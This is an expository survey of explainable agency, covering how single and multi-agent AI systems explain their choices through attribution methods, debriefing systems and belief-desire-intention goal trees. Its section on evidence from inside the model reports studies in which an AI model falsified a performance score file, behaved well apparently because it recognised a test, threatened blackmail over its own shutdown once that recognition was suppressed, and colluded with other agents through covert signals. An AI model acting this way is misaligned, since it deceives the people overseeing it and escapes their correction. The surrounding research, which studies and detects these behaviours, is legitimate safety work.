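# Explaining what agents do and how groups of agents reach outcomes

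## What it means to explain an agent

Explainable agency is the ability of an autonomous agent to explain its decisions in terms that people understand. In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions over time in pursuit of goals. Examples include a self-driving car, a computer-controlled soldier in a training game, and a program that researches and books a trip. The idea of explainable agency is older than the current generation of software agents, but their rise has brought it into discussions of risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, names legibility as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents and lists it separately from auditability. The separation makes sense because a system's owner can have a complete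 log of what it did and still not understand why.

Agents also work in groups. A person may then want to know why one agent did what it did, or how several of them produced a result that none could have produced alone.

### A team of three robots

One small example illustrates most of the vocabulary. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) describes a drone and two ground robots, Ground 1 and Ground 2, on a grid that contains a victim, a fire and an obstacle. Rescuing the victim requires the drone and one ground robot, and clearing the obstacle requires both ground robots. Any robot can put out the fire alone, but the obstacle blocks the way. A robot detects a task only from a neighbouring square. In the team's most probable run, the drone and Ground 2 rescued the victim, then the two ground robots cleared the obstacle, and finally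 the drone put out the fire.

Each robot acts on a policy, a written or learned rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes the policy of agent i as πᵢ(hᵢ) = aᵢ, where hᵢ is the history of everything that agent has itself observed and done so far and aᵢ is the action it takes. The history matters because a robot that sees only the neighbouring squares has to remember where it saw the victim. Together, the policies of all the robots form a joint policy.

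These robots learned their policies through reinforcement learning, in which agents try actions, receive a number called a reward, and adjust their policies to increase their total reward over time. In the cooperative setting that Amato describes, the whole team receives a single reward, R(s, **a**), which depends on the state of the world s and on the combined action **a** of all the agents. Ground 1 therefore receives the same reward for the rescue as the two robots that carried it out.

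A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, though their goals may differ. Suppose each robot earned a reward only for the tasks it worked on. Ground 1 would still need Ground 2's help at the obstacle, but afterwards it would gain by reaching the fire before the others. Game theorists call a situation in which interests partly agree and partly conflict a mixed-motive game.

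Under centralised control, one controller receives every robot's observations and chooses all their actions at once. This allows close coordination, but the number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot has six possible actions, the controller chooses among 6³ = 216 combinations for three robots and about ten million for nine. Under decentralised control, each robot acts only on its own history. According to Amato, the most common arrangement combines the two, with agents learning with access to shared information, such as one another's policies, and then acting without it.

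### Two questions

Someone watching the rescue might ask why Ground 2 went to the victim. The answer depends on which alternative they have in mind. If they want to know why Ground 2 went to the victim *rather than to the obstacle*, the answer has to do with priorities, or with the robot not yet having seen the obstacle. If they want to know why Ground 2 went *rather than Ground 1*, the answer is probably that Ground 2 was nearer. Questions of the form "why this rather than that?" are called contrastive questions. People often leave the second half unspoken, so an explainer has to work out which alternative they mean.

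Now suppose the observer asks why the fire burned until last. The rescue occupies one ground robot and clearing the obstacle requires both, so the two jobs cannot overlap, and the robots must clear the obstacle before they can fight the fire. Once the team starts with the victim, the fire comes last whatever the robots prefer, so no robot need have decided that it should. Had the ground robots cleared the obstacle first, one could have fought the fire while the other helped the drone with the victim, and the team would have finished in two rounds of work instead of three, ignoring travel time. Even a full account of Ground 2's reasons would explain only part of this, because the outcome also depends on how the tasks and the three policies fit together.

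Explanations of agents have to answer two questions: why an agent chose its strategy, and how a group of agents together reached an outcome. A good answer to the first question often mentions other agents. For example, Ground 2 may wait beside the victim only because the drone has not arrived. But explaining each agent's choice is not enough to explain how the group reached its outcome.

Decentralised control widens the gap. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that such agents act without a common clock and that each observes only its own contribution and reward. If each robot in the rescue example keeps a private log, the drone's log lists the victim, then the fire. Ground 2's lists the victim, then the obstacle, and Ground 1's lists only the obstacle. From these logs we can tell that the victim came first,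 but not whether the obstacle or the fire came next, because no robot worked on both. To settle the order of events, which is only the beginning of an explanation, we also need to know from the map that the obstacle blocked the way to the fire.

The same division appears in work on today's software agents, where one program often hands parts of a job to others. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, distinguish "action-process" explanations, which lay out what the system did, in what order and why, from "coordination" explanations, which cover how the system split the task among agents, whether those agents were really independent, and how it resolved their disagreements. They add a third type, about uncertainty. They worry that a user who sees several agents agree will take the agreement as a check on the answer, when the agents may share the same assumptions.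 This is a position paper with no user tests, but the worry is plausible, since three robots that all rely on one faulty map will agree about where the victim is even if they are wrong.

Some agents also have to balance the wishes of several people, such as two commanders who rank tasks differently. A person may then ask whose wishes counted.

### Records, reports and answers

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) named explainable agency and gave it its standard definition in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. They start with an agent that has complex objectives, needs extended activity to meet them, and has relevant background knowledge. Such an agent must produce records of the decisions it made while planning, acting and monitoring its progress, summarize its activity in terms people can follow, and give understandable answers to questions about particular choices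 and the reasons for them. Their model is the military debriefing, in which a robot returns from a mission, reports, and then takes questions from a supervisor. They consider this far harder than explaining single choices as they arise, as a recommender system does.

From this they derive four abilities. Imagine, to see what each involves, that Ground 2 makes its own plans.

It must explain the decisions it made while planning by stating the options it considered, what it expected from each, and why it preferred one. Ground 2 would have to report that it considered starting with the obstacle, expected that order to finish the whole job sooner, and still put the victim first because a victim can die and a fire in an empty corner is less urgent. If it never considered the obstacle, it should report that too.

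An agent that explains itself must report what it did, at whatever level of detail the listener wants, and connect those actions to its inferences, goals and plans. "Rescued the victim, then helped clear the obstacle" is enough for a commander. An engineer may want every move, including the steps when Ground 2 stood still, and the explanation that it had inferred the drone was on its way. Langley and colleagues think this matters most in minefields, under the sea and in space, where robots will work in conditions inhospitable to people.

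An agent must explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. If a wall collapses across Ground 2's route, the robot should be able to describe the detour and its reasons for taking it. On request, it should also be able to explain what would have been better in hindsight and what it would have done if the wall had not collapsed. For the rescue team, the hindsight answer might well be that clearing the obstacle first would have been quicker.

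Finally, it must express all this in concepts that people use, which Langley and colleagues take to be beliefs, goals and activities. The robot may store its knowledge in any form, but a list of grid coordinates and estimated values does not answer a person's question about a victim.

Langley and colleagues admit that an agent could have all four abilities and still explain itself badly, so they also suggest ways to judge the quality of its explanations. People could rate the answers for clarity and the agent for the trust it inspires. They also suggest a more objective test, which checks whether people can predict what the agent will do in new situations after talking with it. This test seems much better than the ratings, because a smooth but false explanation could earn high ratings but would be a poor guide to what the agent does next.

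Langley and colleagues name three elements an agent needs to do all this. The first is explainable content. The agent has to represent states, actions and plans in terms people understand, as well as the choices it faced and the criteria it applied. Ground 2, for example, has to store "victim", "obstacle" and "needs two robots" as items it can refer to. The second is an episodic memory, which stores particular events rather than general knowledge. Ground 2 would use it to record the options it considered, the values it gave them, the moves it made and when the wall came down. Langley and colleagues liken these records to the "think-aloud" transcripts that psychologists collect from people solving problems. The third is access to that memory. The agent has to interpret a question, find the relevant episode and report it intelligibly, asking for clarification if the question is ambiguous. For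 example, a commander who asks "why did you wait?" may mean the pause beside the victim or the one at the obstacle.

Recent designs follow the same outline. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) turns the stored record of a software agent's run into a structured step-by-step report and then into a short narrative for the user, which an auditor can check against the report. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) routes all of a robot's information to one central unit, which contains both the decision-making component and the explaining component, because any part of the system that runs entirely apart from that unit will be hard to explain. This is sound engineering advice for a single robot, but it also implies that a decentralised team will be hard to explain, since each robot runs apart from the others and no unit has information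 about the whole team.

The 2017 definition makes two assumptions that matter for all later work. First, it assumes a single agent explaining itself. Even if each of the three robots had a perfect episodic memory, the reason the fire was left until last might not be in any of their memories. Second, it assumes the agent plans by searching through options, so that it has options and reasons to record. A policy learned through reinforcement learning may contain neither. Once trained, it maps what the robot has seen to what the robot does next.

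In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) says that an agent has explainable agency if it can provide, "on request, the reasons for its activities". A plausible story made up afterwards does not count, and he says that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice". The rescue robots of Boggess and colleagues do not meet this standard, since a separate program produces their explanations by observing the trained team and describing its behaviour from outside. The standard may be too strict, since Langley concedes that people's reports of their own reasons are seldom perfect, and a description from outside can still be accurate and useful. But he is right that describing what a policy does is different from giving the reasons behind it, and a user who confuses the two may rely on an explanation in cases it does not cover.

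### From replayed rules to explainable agency

Doctors were among the first people to demand explanations from an AI system. In the 1970s, the expert system MYCIN applied a large set of rules to patient data to diagnose illness and suggest treatment. Developers of such systems soon found that physicians would not accept a diagnosis without knowing how the system had reached it, so they made the systems explain their reasoning. Some early systems did this by replaying it rule by rule.

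Traces of rules worked poorly as explanations. According to *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994), they contain too much detail about the program and too little about the subject matter or why the designers wrote the rules as they did. The problem is worse for an agent that acts over time. In Johnson's simulated fighter pilot, more than 6,000 rules fired during a typical run, too many for someone to read just to learn why the pilot launched a missile.

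Johnson's system, Debrief, discarded the trace but stored enough to reconstruct the situation in which the simulated pilot had made a decision. When a user asked about that decision, Debrief reran the pilot's decision-making program in the same situation, then removed facts one at a time and ran it again. If the pilot now chose differently, the missing fact had mattered. Debrief needed seven such reruns to explain why the pilot had started using its weapons, and it listed a few factors, including that the other aircraft was known to be hostile. It could also report that the pilot might have flown closer in slightly different circumstances. US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried Debrief found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour, though Johnson gives no scores. They also kept asking why the simulated pilot held its beliefs, and Johnson added a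 question type for that.

Ten years later, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) applied explanation to a group of agents. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* describes Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army officers in which the player commands about 120 simulated soldiers. The software broke each platoon's order into tasks for squads and smaller teams and logged every step. After the mission, the player could click on a soldier and choose from a fixed menu of questions about the platoon's mission, progress, division into smaller units, casualties and ammunition. An answer might list the two steps of clearing a building and the squad assigned to each.

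That comes close to explaining a group, but it covers only who did what. The program had no information about why soldiers secure a building's perimeter before they assault it, so it could not answer a player who asked. Langley and colleagues credit both military systems with handling counterfactual questions, about what would have happened otherwise. This is true of Debrief but not of Full Spectrum Command, since van Lent and colleagues state that their system ran no "what if" simulations. In a 2003 Army evaluation, 60 percent of the soldiers thought the game had high training value, but the reported results did not cover the explanations. Early versions also explained what squads and smaller teams were doing. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep players' attention on the platoons and partly because they accurately showed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine.

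Interest in agents that explain themselves grew quickly in the 2010s. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 62 papers on the subject, 2 of them from 2009 and 18 from 2018. Many were purely conceptual, lacked an evaluation or used fairly simple scenarios. Nearly all dealt with an agent explaining itself to a human user, and very few had agents explaining themselves to one another. According to the review, people tend to attribute beliefs and intentions to a robot whether or not it explains itself. When it doesn't, they make up their own explanation, which may be wrong and in some settings dangerous.

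*Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*, a 2024 book edited by Silvia Tulli and David Aha, keeps the records, summaries and answers in its definition, but refers to decisions made during an agent's "reasoning" where Langley and colleagues had specified the making, carrying out and monitoring of plans. The looser wording allows for chapters on reinforcement learning, including one on teams whose learned policies are decision trees that a person can read. The book also distinguishes explainable agency from interpretable machine learning, which typically helps experts understand a learned model and its decisions, for instance through feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in one output. Explainable agency uses a broader range of techniques and serves more kinds of people, including end users, and the book holds that studies with human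 subjects are the best way to evaluate it. Knowing which sensor reading weighed most in a single left turn may be enough for an engineer debugging the drone, but it doesn't tell the commander why the fire was left until last.

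## The case for explaining agents rather than models

A model-level explanation describes how a model's inputs, weights or internal activity produced one output. An agent-level explanation describes why an agent acted as it did, in terms of its goals, its beliefs, its alternatives and the other agents around it. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Transparency in Agentic AI*, that most research on explaining AI still deals with single outputs. They and others argue that such work is not enough to explain agents built on large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Whether they are right depends on what the existing methods compute.

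### How feature attribution works

Suppose a bank's model gives each loan application a score between 0 and 1, and one application scores 0.8. Feature attribution would assign a share of that score to the applicant's income and another to their debt.

One widely used method, LIME (2016), makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, to the resulting scores, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The formula's weights are the explanation. They describe how the model behaves near this one application and may be quite wrong for a different applicant.

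SHAP (2017) uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members. Each contributor receives its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the contributors could join. Suppose the loan model gives a score of 0.2 with no inputs, 0.5 with income alone, 0.3 with debt alone and 0.8 with both. (This applicant has little debt, so that input raises the score too.)

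| Order of joining | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Debt, then income | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

For a set N of n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score with only the inputs in S. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, it equals ½ each time.

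*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that this is the only way of dividing the total that has four properties. The shares add up to the whole, so 0.4 and 0.2 account for the full rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Inputs that always add the same amount get the same share, and an input that never adds anything gets zero. If we add two scores together, each input's share of the combined score is the sum of its shares of the two separate scores.

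Income alone raises the score by 0.3 and debt alone by 0.1, and the remaining 0.2 appears only when the model has both. The Shapley value splits this interaction evenly between the two inputs, so nobody could tell from the final shares that it existed. Most models also cannot run with an empty field, so SHAP fills the gap with typical values from other applications. The number of subsets doubles with every input and passes a million at 20 inputs, so software often estimates the Shapley values.

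A saliency map highlights the pixels of an image, or the words of a text, according to how strongly a small change in each would affect the output. Mechanistic interpretability examines a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to find the concepts they represent and the steps that lead to the output.

### The argument against stopping at the model

In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that agents need new explanation methods designed for whole systems. They give four reasons. An agent acts over time, so the step where a failure appears may not be the step that caused it. Outcomes arise from interactions between agents as well as from what happens within each one. Explaining each component separately does not explain the whole system. And applying SHAP to a system's components requires a value for every subset of them,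 including subsets that cannot run. They report no experiments, so their premises have to be judged on their own merits or on other people's evidence.

The premise about time is the easiest to accept. In their example, an agent misperceives something, and the mistake narrows its reasoning two steps later, leads it to choose the wrong tool after four and causes a visible failure after seven. An explanation of the final step might correctly show why the agent acted as it did, given the information it had then, but miss the original mistake.

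*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from 50 airline customer-service tasks, in which an agent searches for, rebooks and cancels flights. A second language model read the log of each run, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and flagged violations of six rules. The agent succeeded in 37.5 percent of the runs flagged for losing track of the state of the task, compared with 73.5 percent of the others. The size of the gap is uncertain, because only 16 runs were flagged for this fault and the percentages imply 31 successes in total, while the paper elsewhere counts 28. But losing track happens over many steps, so an explanation of any single step would not capture it.

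Chaduvula and colleagues also trained a simple model on the same runs to predict success from the six flags, then used SHAP to find which flags most influenced its predictions. Keeping to the user's intent had the most influence, followed by keeping track of the task. The result did not show where any particular run had gone wrong. They take this as a limit of attribution, though it seems to me mostly a limit of the inputs.

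 Six yes-or-no flags per run contain no information about individual steps, so no method could have found the faulty step from them.

Attribution may also be able to explain behavior that unfolds over several steps, because a language-model agent's input normally includes the record of its earlier actions. When the agent chooses its seventh action, for example, it has the record of the first six. Attribution applied to the seventh choice can therefore point back to an early misreading, and someone can apply it again to find what produced the misreading. The premise rules out explaining one step in isolation, which is a narrower conclusion than Zhu and colleagues draw.

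Outcomes that arise from the interaction between agents are harder to explain this way. Suppose the bank assigns its loan applications to two agents, one that verifies identity and one that verifies income, and each has instructions to wait for the other's approval, so no application is ever processed. Attribution applied to either agent would correctly identify the missing approval as the reason it waited, but neither result would show that the two were deadlocked. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that the performance of language-model teams depends on the workflow, the lines of communication and the handling of intermediate products, as well as on which agents take part.

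Still, anyone who puts the two agents' explanations side by side, with a note of who waits for whom, can see the deadlock at once. The deadlock confirms that explanations of components fail to explain the outcome when the connections between them are left out. Zhu and colleagues seem to claim more when they say that system-level behaviour does not reduce to the sum of component-level explanations, but they give no reason to think that explaining both the components and their connections would fall short.

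They also raise practical worries. A saliency map is about pixels, attention weights are about words, and a log is about actions, so an engineer with all three cannot easily tell whether the camera or the choice of tool caused a failure. A system that serves many users at once also generates thousands of such explanations, and the engineer must find the ones for the failed request. These obstacles are real, but they don't look permanent. The engineer could replace each component's output with a correct one and measure how often the task then succeeds, which would allow the effects of the camera and the choice of tool to be compared directly. Zhu and colleagues themselves call for ways to translate between types of explanation, which would make little sense if translation were impossible.

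Zhu and colleagues consider a pipeline in which perception feeds planning, reasoning and tool use. Without perception the other components have nothing to work on, so most subsets of the components are either undefined or bound to fail. This is a good point, but their further claim that SHAP cannot divide the credit because the components multiply one another's effects is wrong as stated.

*HiveMind* (2025), which describes a method for improving teams of language-model agents, handles the undefined subsets by assigning zero to any subset that cannot produce an output. The Shapley values are then defined and exact, but they are not very useful, because in a pipeline of n indispensable parts each part gets 1/n of the credit, however well or badly it works. For example, a pipeline made up of a record collector and a decider might succeed in 72 percent of cases when both run and never when either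 is missing. Whichever part joins second adds the whole 0.72, so each gets 0.36 when the two orders are averaged.

We learn more by replacing a part than by removing it. Suppose the collector is right 90 percent of the time and a cheap substitute 60 percent, while the decider is right 80 percent of the time and its substitute 50 percent. If the pipeline's success rate is the product of the two parts' rates, it is 0.30 with both substitutes, 0.45 with only the real collector, 0.48 with only the real decider and 0.72 with both real parts. The Shapley values are now 0.195 for the collector and 0.225 for the decider. Shapley values can handle this multiplication, as they did the interaction between income and debt. However, they depend on the choice of substitutes, and an average contribution to success does not explain any particular failure.

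### What evidence from inside the model adds

Zhu and colleagues concede that existing methods still work on single components, especially those that handle perception. If the drone in the rescue team flew to an orange tarpaulin instead of the fire, a saliency map of its camera image would be a good first check. Chaduvula and colleagues found attribution fairly dependable on a task of this kind, sorting job adverts into IT and non-IT. When they altered the adverts slightly, the ranking of influential words stayed much the same for a simple classifier (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical ranking) but changed more for a small neural network (0.61). A stable ranking can still be wrong, but "software" pushed adverts towards IT and "accounting" pushed them away, as expected.

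Model-level evidence can also reveal what an agent's behaviour and stated reasons do not. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a way to read words from the activations of Claude, the company's language model. For each word in the vocabulary, researchers find the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later, then list the words whose patterns are active. In one pre-release test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. The list included "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures.

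A second test gives stronger evidence because the researchers intervened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. It never resorted to blackmail, but internal patterns associated with "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns and reran the test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising a test. Someone with only the original transcript might have attributed that behaviour to the model's principles. Explaining the behaviour by what the agent believed is an agent-level explanation, but the researchers reached it with model-level methods. These are selected examples, and Anthropic calls the method imperfect.

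Similar work on groups examines outcomes that arise between agents. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, built a set of tests in which some agents receive private instructions to collude, for instance to steer a committee's vote. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, on the committees and tested them on a blackjack game in which one player signals the card count to another through innocent-looking table talk. For each of four models, the best method scored 0.99 to 1.00 at separating colluding from honest games, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A Claude model that had seen examples of the committee collusion, but read only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

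Rose and colleagues also used other researchers' tests in which agents began colluding without being told to. In one test, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so a log of their messages would have been nearly useless as an explanation. But the probes carried over only partly to this uninstructed collusion, which is the kind an operator would most want to detect.

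*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) applied Anthropic's readout to the same tests. Words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse were active in 86 of 100 colluding committee members just before they replied, compared with 33 of the same 100 agents under honest instructions. Some of those words may echo the instructions to collude. The blackjack game provides firmer evidence. When Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the internal patterns for "hot" and "negative", two of the possible card counts, the receiving player read 57 percent of negative hands as hot, up from 2 percent. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect. This shows that the receiver decoded the signal through those patterns, which nobody could have established from the table talk alone.

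Their method for detecting collusion without labelled examples compares what pairs of agents have in common. It scored 0.92 on the committees but 0.52, close to guessing, when agents had different roles, as they do in many working teams. It also cannot distinguish the colluding pair from the other two agents in a group of four.

Finding a concept inside a model is easier than showing what the concept does there. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a small language model as it navigated live websites. About a third of its 2,071 actions were ones the page did not offer, such as typing into a search box that wasn't there. A probe predicted these errors with a score of 0.80 before the model began writing the action. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85 percent of the errors and spoiled 7 percent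 of the valid actions, but much of the effect disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions.

Explaining the errors was harder than predicting them. Adjusting the parts of the network that seemed responsible corrected at most 8.9 percent of the errors. The source of the agent's information also varied. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value before, and when the researchers corrupted the list of available actions, it recovered the value from its own history. Methods that trace a behaviour to a few components at one step work badly under these conditions. Aghzal and colleagues confirm the premise about time with evidence from interpretability research, and they approvingly cite the argument for combining internal and behavioural analysis.

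Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, apply a stricter test to internal readouts by checking whether they help predict what a model would do if the prompt were different. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. They gave another language model the original transcript and asked it to predict the effect of such edits, with or without one of three tools for reading activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. One tool's output explicitly linked cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

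This result is serious but limited in scope. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier audits of models that researchers had trained to hide a quirk. Most of the transcripts came from ordinary conversations and only about 9 percent came from agents. The tools did not include Anthropic's readout. The predictor could only read activations, whereas the most convincing results on blackmail and blackjack came from changing them.

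Causal explanations do not always require access to the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues identified a cause of Gemma's error by editing the prompt and running it again. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore goes too far in arguing that we cannot distinguish correlation from causation without a mechanistic understanding of group failures. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) takes the more sensible view that interpreting a group of agents requires converging evidence from several sources, internal and external.

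Researchers now apply attribution to agents as well. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) presents a method that scores the parts of an agent's run for their influence on a chosen action, then narrows the search to individual sentences. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) offers a benchmark for such methods, which rank user messages, tool results, memories and other events. Other researchers use Shapley values to divide credit among whole agents. The arithmetic that splits a loan score between income and debt can therefore also be applied to events and agents, so the complaint about pixels and words is about the choice of units. But a ranking of events leaves out the agent's goal. It might show that an old message led an agent to cancel a flight, but not what the agent was trying to achieve by cancelling it.

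### Insufficient, unnecessary, or essential for trust

Three claims are easy to confuse: that model-level explanation is not enough for agents, that it is unnecessary, and that trust in agents depends on agent-level explanation.

The arguments support the claim that explaining models is not enough to explain what agents do. The example of the deadlocked loan agents is enough to establish this, since a perfect account of either model's output would not explain the outcome. The *Transparency in Agentic AI* survey adds that users want to know why they got a result, how the agent arrived at it and what it means for them. Even a complete description of a network's computations would not answer the last question, because the answer depends on the user's circumstances.

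It would be better to speak of explaining agents as well as models. Zhu and colleagues call model-level explanation essential for understanding individual modules, and nothing in the argument for explaining agents shows that it is unnecessary. The evidence on collusion suggests that it can be essential for understanding groups too, when agents leave their coordination out of their messages.

The claim about trust needs evidence about how people respond to explanations, which premises about pipelines and time steps cannot provide. Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, distinguish trust, a user's willingness to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, which is whether the system behaves safely, fairly and predictably enough to deserve it. Agent-level explanations could help engineers find faults and so make a system more trustworthy. Whether they also make users more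 willing to rely on it, and only when they should, is a separate question. A user might trust an agent on its record alone, or trust a bad one because it gives fluent but false reasons. Zhu and colleagues propose a good test, which is whether explanations help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, but they have not run it.

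## Explaining a choice from the agent's beliefs, goals and plans

Some agents' programs list their goals, current beliefs and available plans, so another program can look up why an agent made a choice instead of guessing from its behaviour. The best-known design of this kind is belief-desire-intention (BDI), which computer scientists based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1980s work on planning. A BDI agent's beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are the outcomes it may try to bring about, and its intentions are the courses of action it has settled on. Programmers usually reserve the word "goal" for a desire the agent has committed to.

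The terms "belief", "goal" and "plan" come from everyday talk about people, and some evidence suggests they suit explanations of machines. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues) draws on the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain deliberate actions by giving reasons. Someone who left a party early might mention a desire (to catch the last train), a belief (that it left at eleven) or a valuing (a hatred of night buses). "Valuing" is Malle's term for liking or disliking an action or its result. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reports de Graaf and Malle's argument that people will expect the same kinds of reasons from artificial agents, because they attribute human-like traits to them.

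In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,300 explanations of what a vehicle did in 14 driving scenarios. Participants rated explanations that gave a purpose well above those that described what would have happened under other conditions, and it made no difference whether a person or a computer was driving. These ratings show which explanations people prefer, but not whether the car had any purpose. In a BDI agent, a word like "goal" at least refers to something in the program.

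### Reading the answer off a tree

Winikoff and colleagues describe a BDI agent's choices with a goal-plan tree. The agent's main goal is at the top and its possible actions are at the bottom. Each goal in between divides into either steps, which the agent must all carry out, or options, from which it picks one. An option can have a condition that must hold before the agent can choose it. An action can have effects, as well as preconditions that must hold before the agent can perform it.

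In one example, Jo, a visiting academic, wants coffee. There is a coffee machine in the kitchen, another in a colleague's office and a coffee shop a few buildings away.

| Option | Condition | Steps, in order | Coffee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Get a card, go to the kitchen, get coffee | Bad | Free |
| Ann's office | Ann is in | Go to the office, take a pod, get coffee | Good | Free |
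| Shop | Jo has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee | Very good | High |

Getting a staff card is itself a goal with two options, using one's own or borrowing a colleague's. Jo cares most about avoiding the kitchen's bad coffee, then saving money, then keeping the walk short.

Suppose Ann is out, a card is available, Jo has money, and Jo goes to the shop. To answer "why did you go to the shop?", the program starts at that action and works upwards. Just above it is the goal of getting coffee from the shop, and above that is the goal of getting coffee. The program reports only the lower goal, since wanting coffee from the shop implies wanting coffee.

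Next the program looks for the beliefs that made this option possible, and finds that Jo had money. Of the other two options, Ann's office was impossible because Ann was out, so the program adds that belief to the answer. The kitchen was possible, so no belief about the facts explains why Jo didn't choose it. The program instead reports that Jo preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. The full answer is that Jo wanted coffee from the shop, had money, couldn't use Ann's machine because Ann was out, and preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.

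If Ann had been in and Jo had still gone to the shop, the answer would leave out Ann's absence and include a preference for the shop over both machines. Each option also has a listed quality, price and distance, so the program can give reasons for a preference, for example that the shop has the best coffee and that quality matters most.

Two more kinds of reason apply to plans that unfold over time. One is that a later action depends on the current one, as when Jo goes to the shop in order to pay there. The other is that an earlier attempt failed. If Jo walks to Ann's office for pod coffee and finds that Ann has just left for a meeting, the agent falls back on another option and includes the failed attempt in its explanation. This provides part of what Langley and colleagues wanted from an agent that departs from its plan.

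An earlier, less complete approach comes from *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer, 2010), which explains the actions of virtual characters in training exercises because trainees learn more when they understand why the characters act as they do. *Explainable Agents (XAg) by Design* (Rodriguez and Thangarajah, 2024) describes this method as having the agent log decisions when it makes them, such as adopting a goal at a certain time, with the designer choosing which decisions to log. There were templates for particular cases but no general rules. Harbers's explanations gave the goal and the beliefs that made the action possible. For Jo, these would be wanting coffee and having money. That doesn't explain why Jo ignored the free coffee in the kitchen, which Winikoff and colleagues explain by including Jo's preferences.

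### Asking why not something else

A full explanation of a choice can be long. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), the coffee-seeking agent takes its own staff card and goes to the kitchen, although it has money and could have borrowed a card. The agent gives six reasons for taking its own card: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred the kitchen to the shop.

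If someone asks why the agent took its own card *instead of a colleague's*, Winikoff's rules remove the goals and conditions that lie above both alternatives in the tree, but keep the choice where the two branches separate. They also remove the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the questioner would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising. The remaining explanation is that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

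On 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive answer stopped growing once the full answer had more than about ten reasons. But how much shorter it is than the full answer depends on where the branches separate. If the question is why the agent took its own card instead of going to the shop, the branches separate at the top of the tree and Winikoff's rules return all six reasons, including Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with choosing the kitchen over the shop.

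### What the user studies found

Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of Jo's behaviour. The two most popular were a preference combined with beliefs, and a specific comparison, such as saying that the coffee Jo chose was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. Both ranked above beliefs alone and Harbers's combination of a goal and beliefs.

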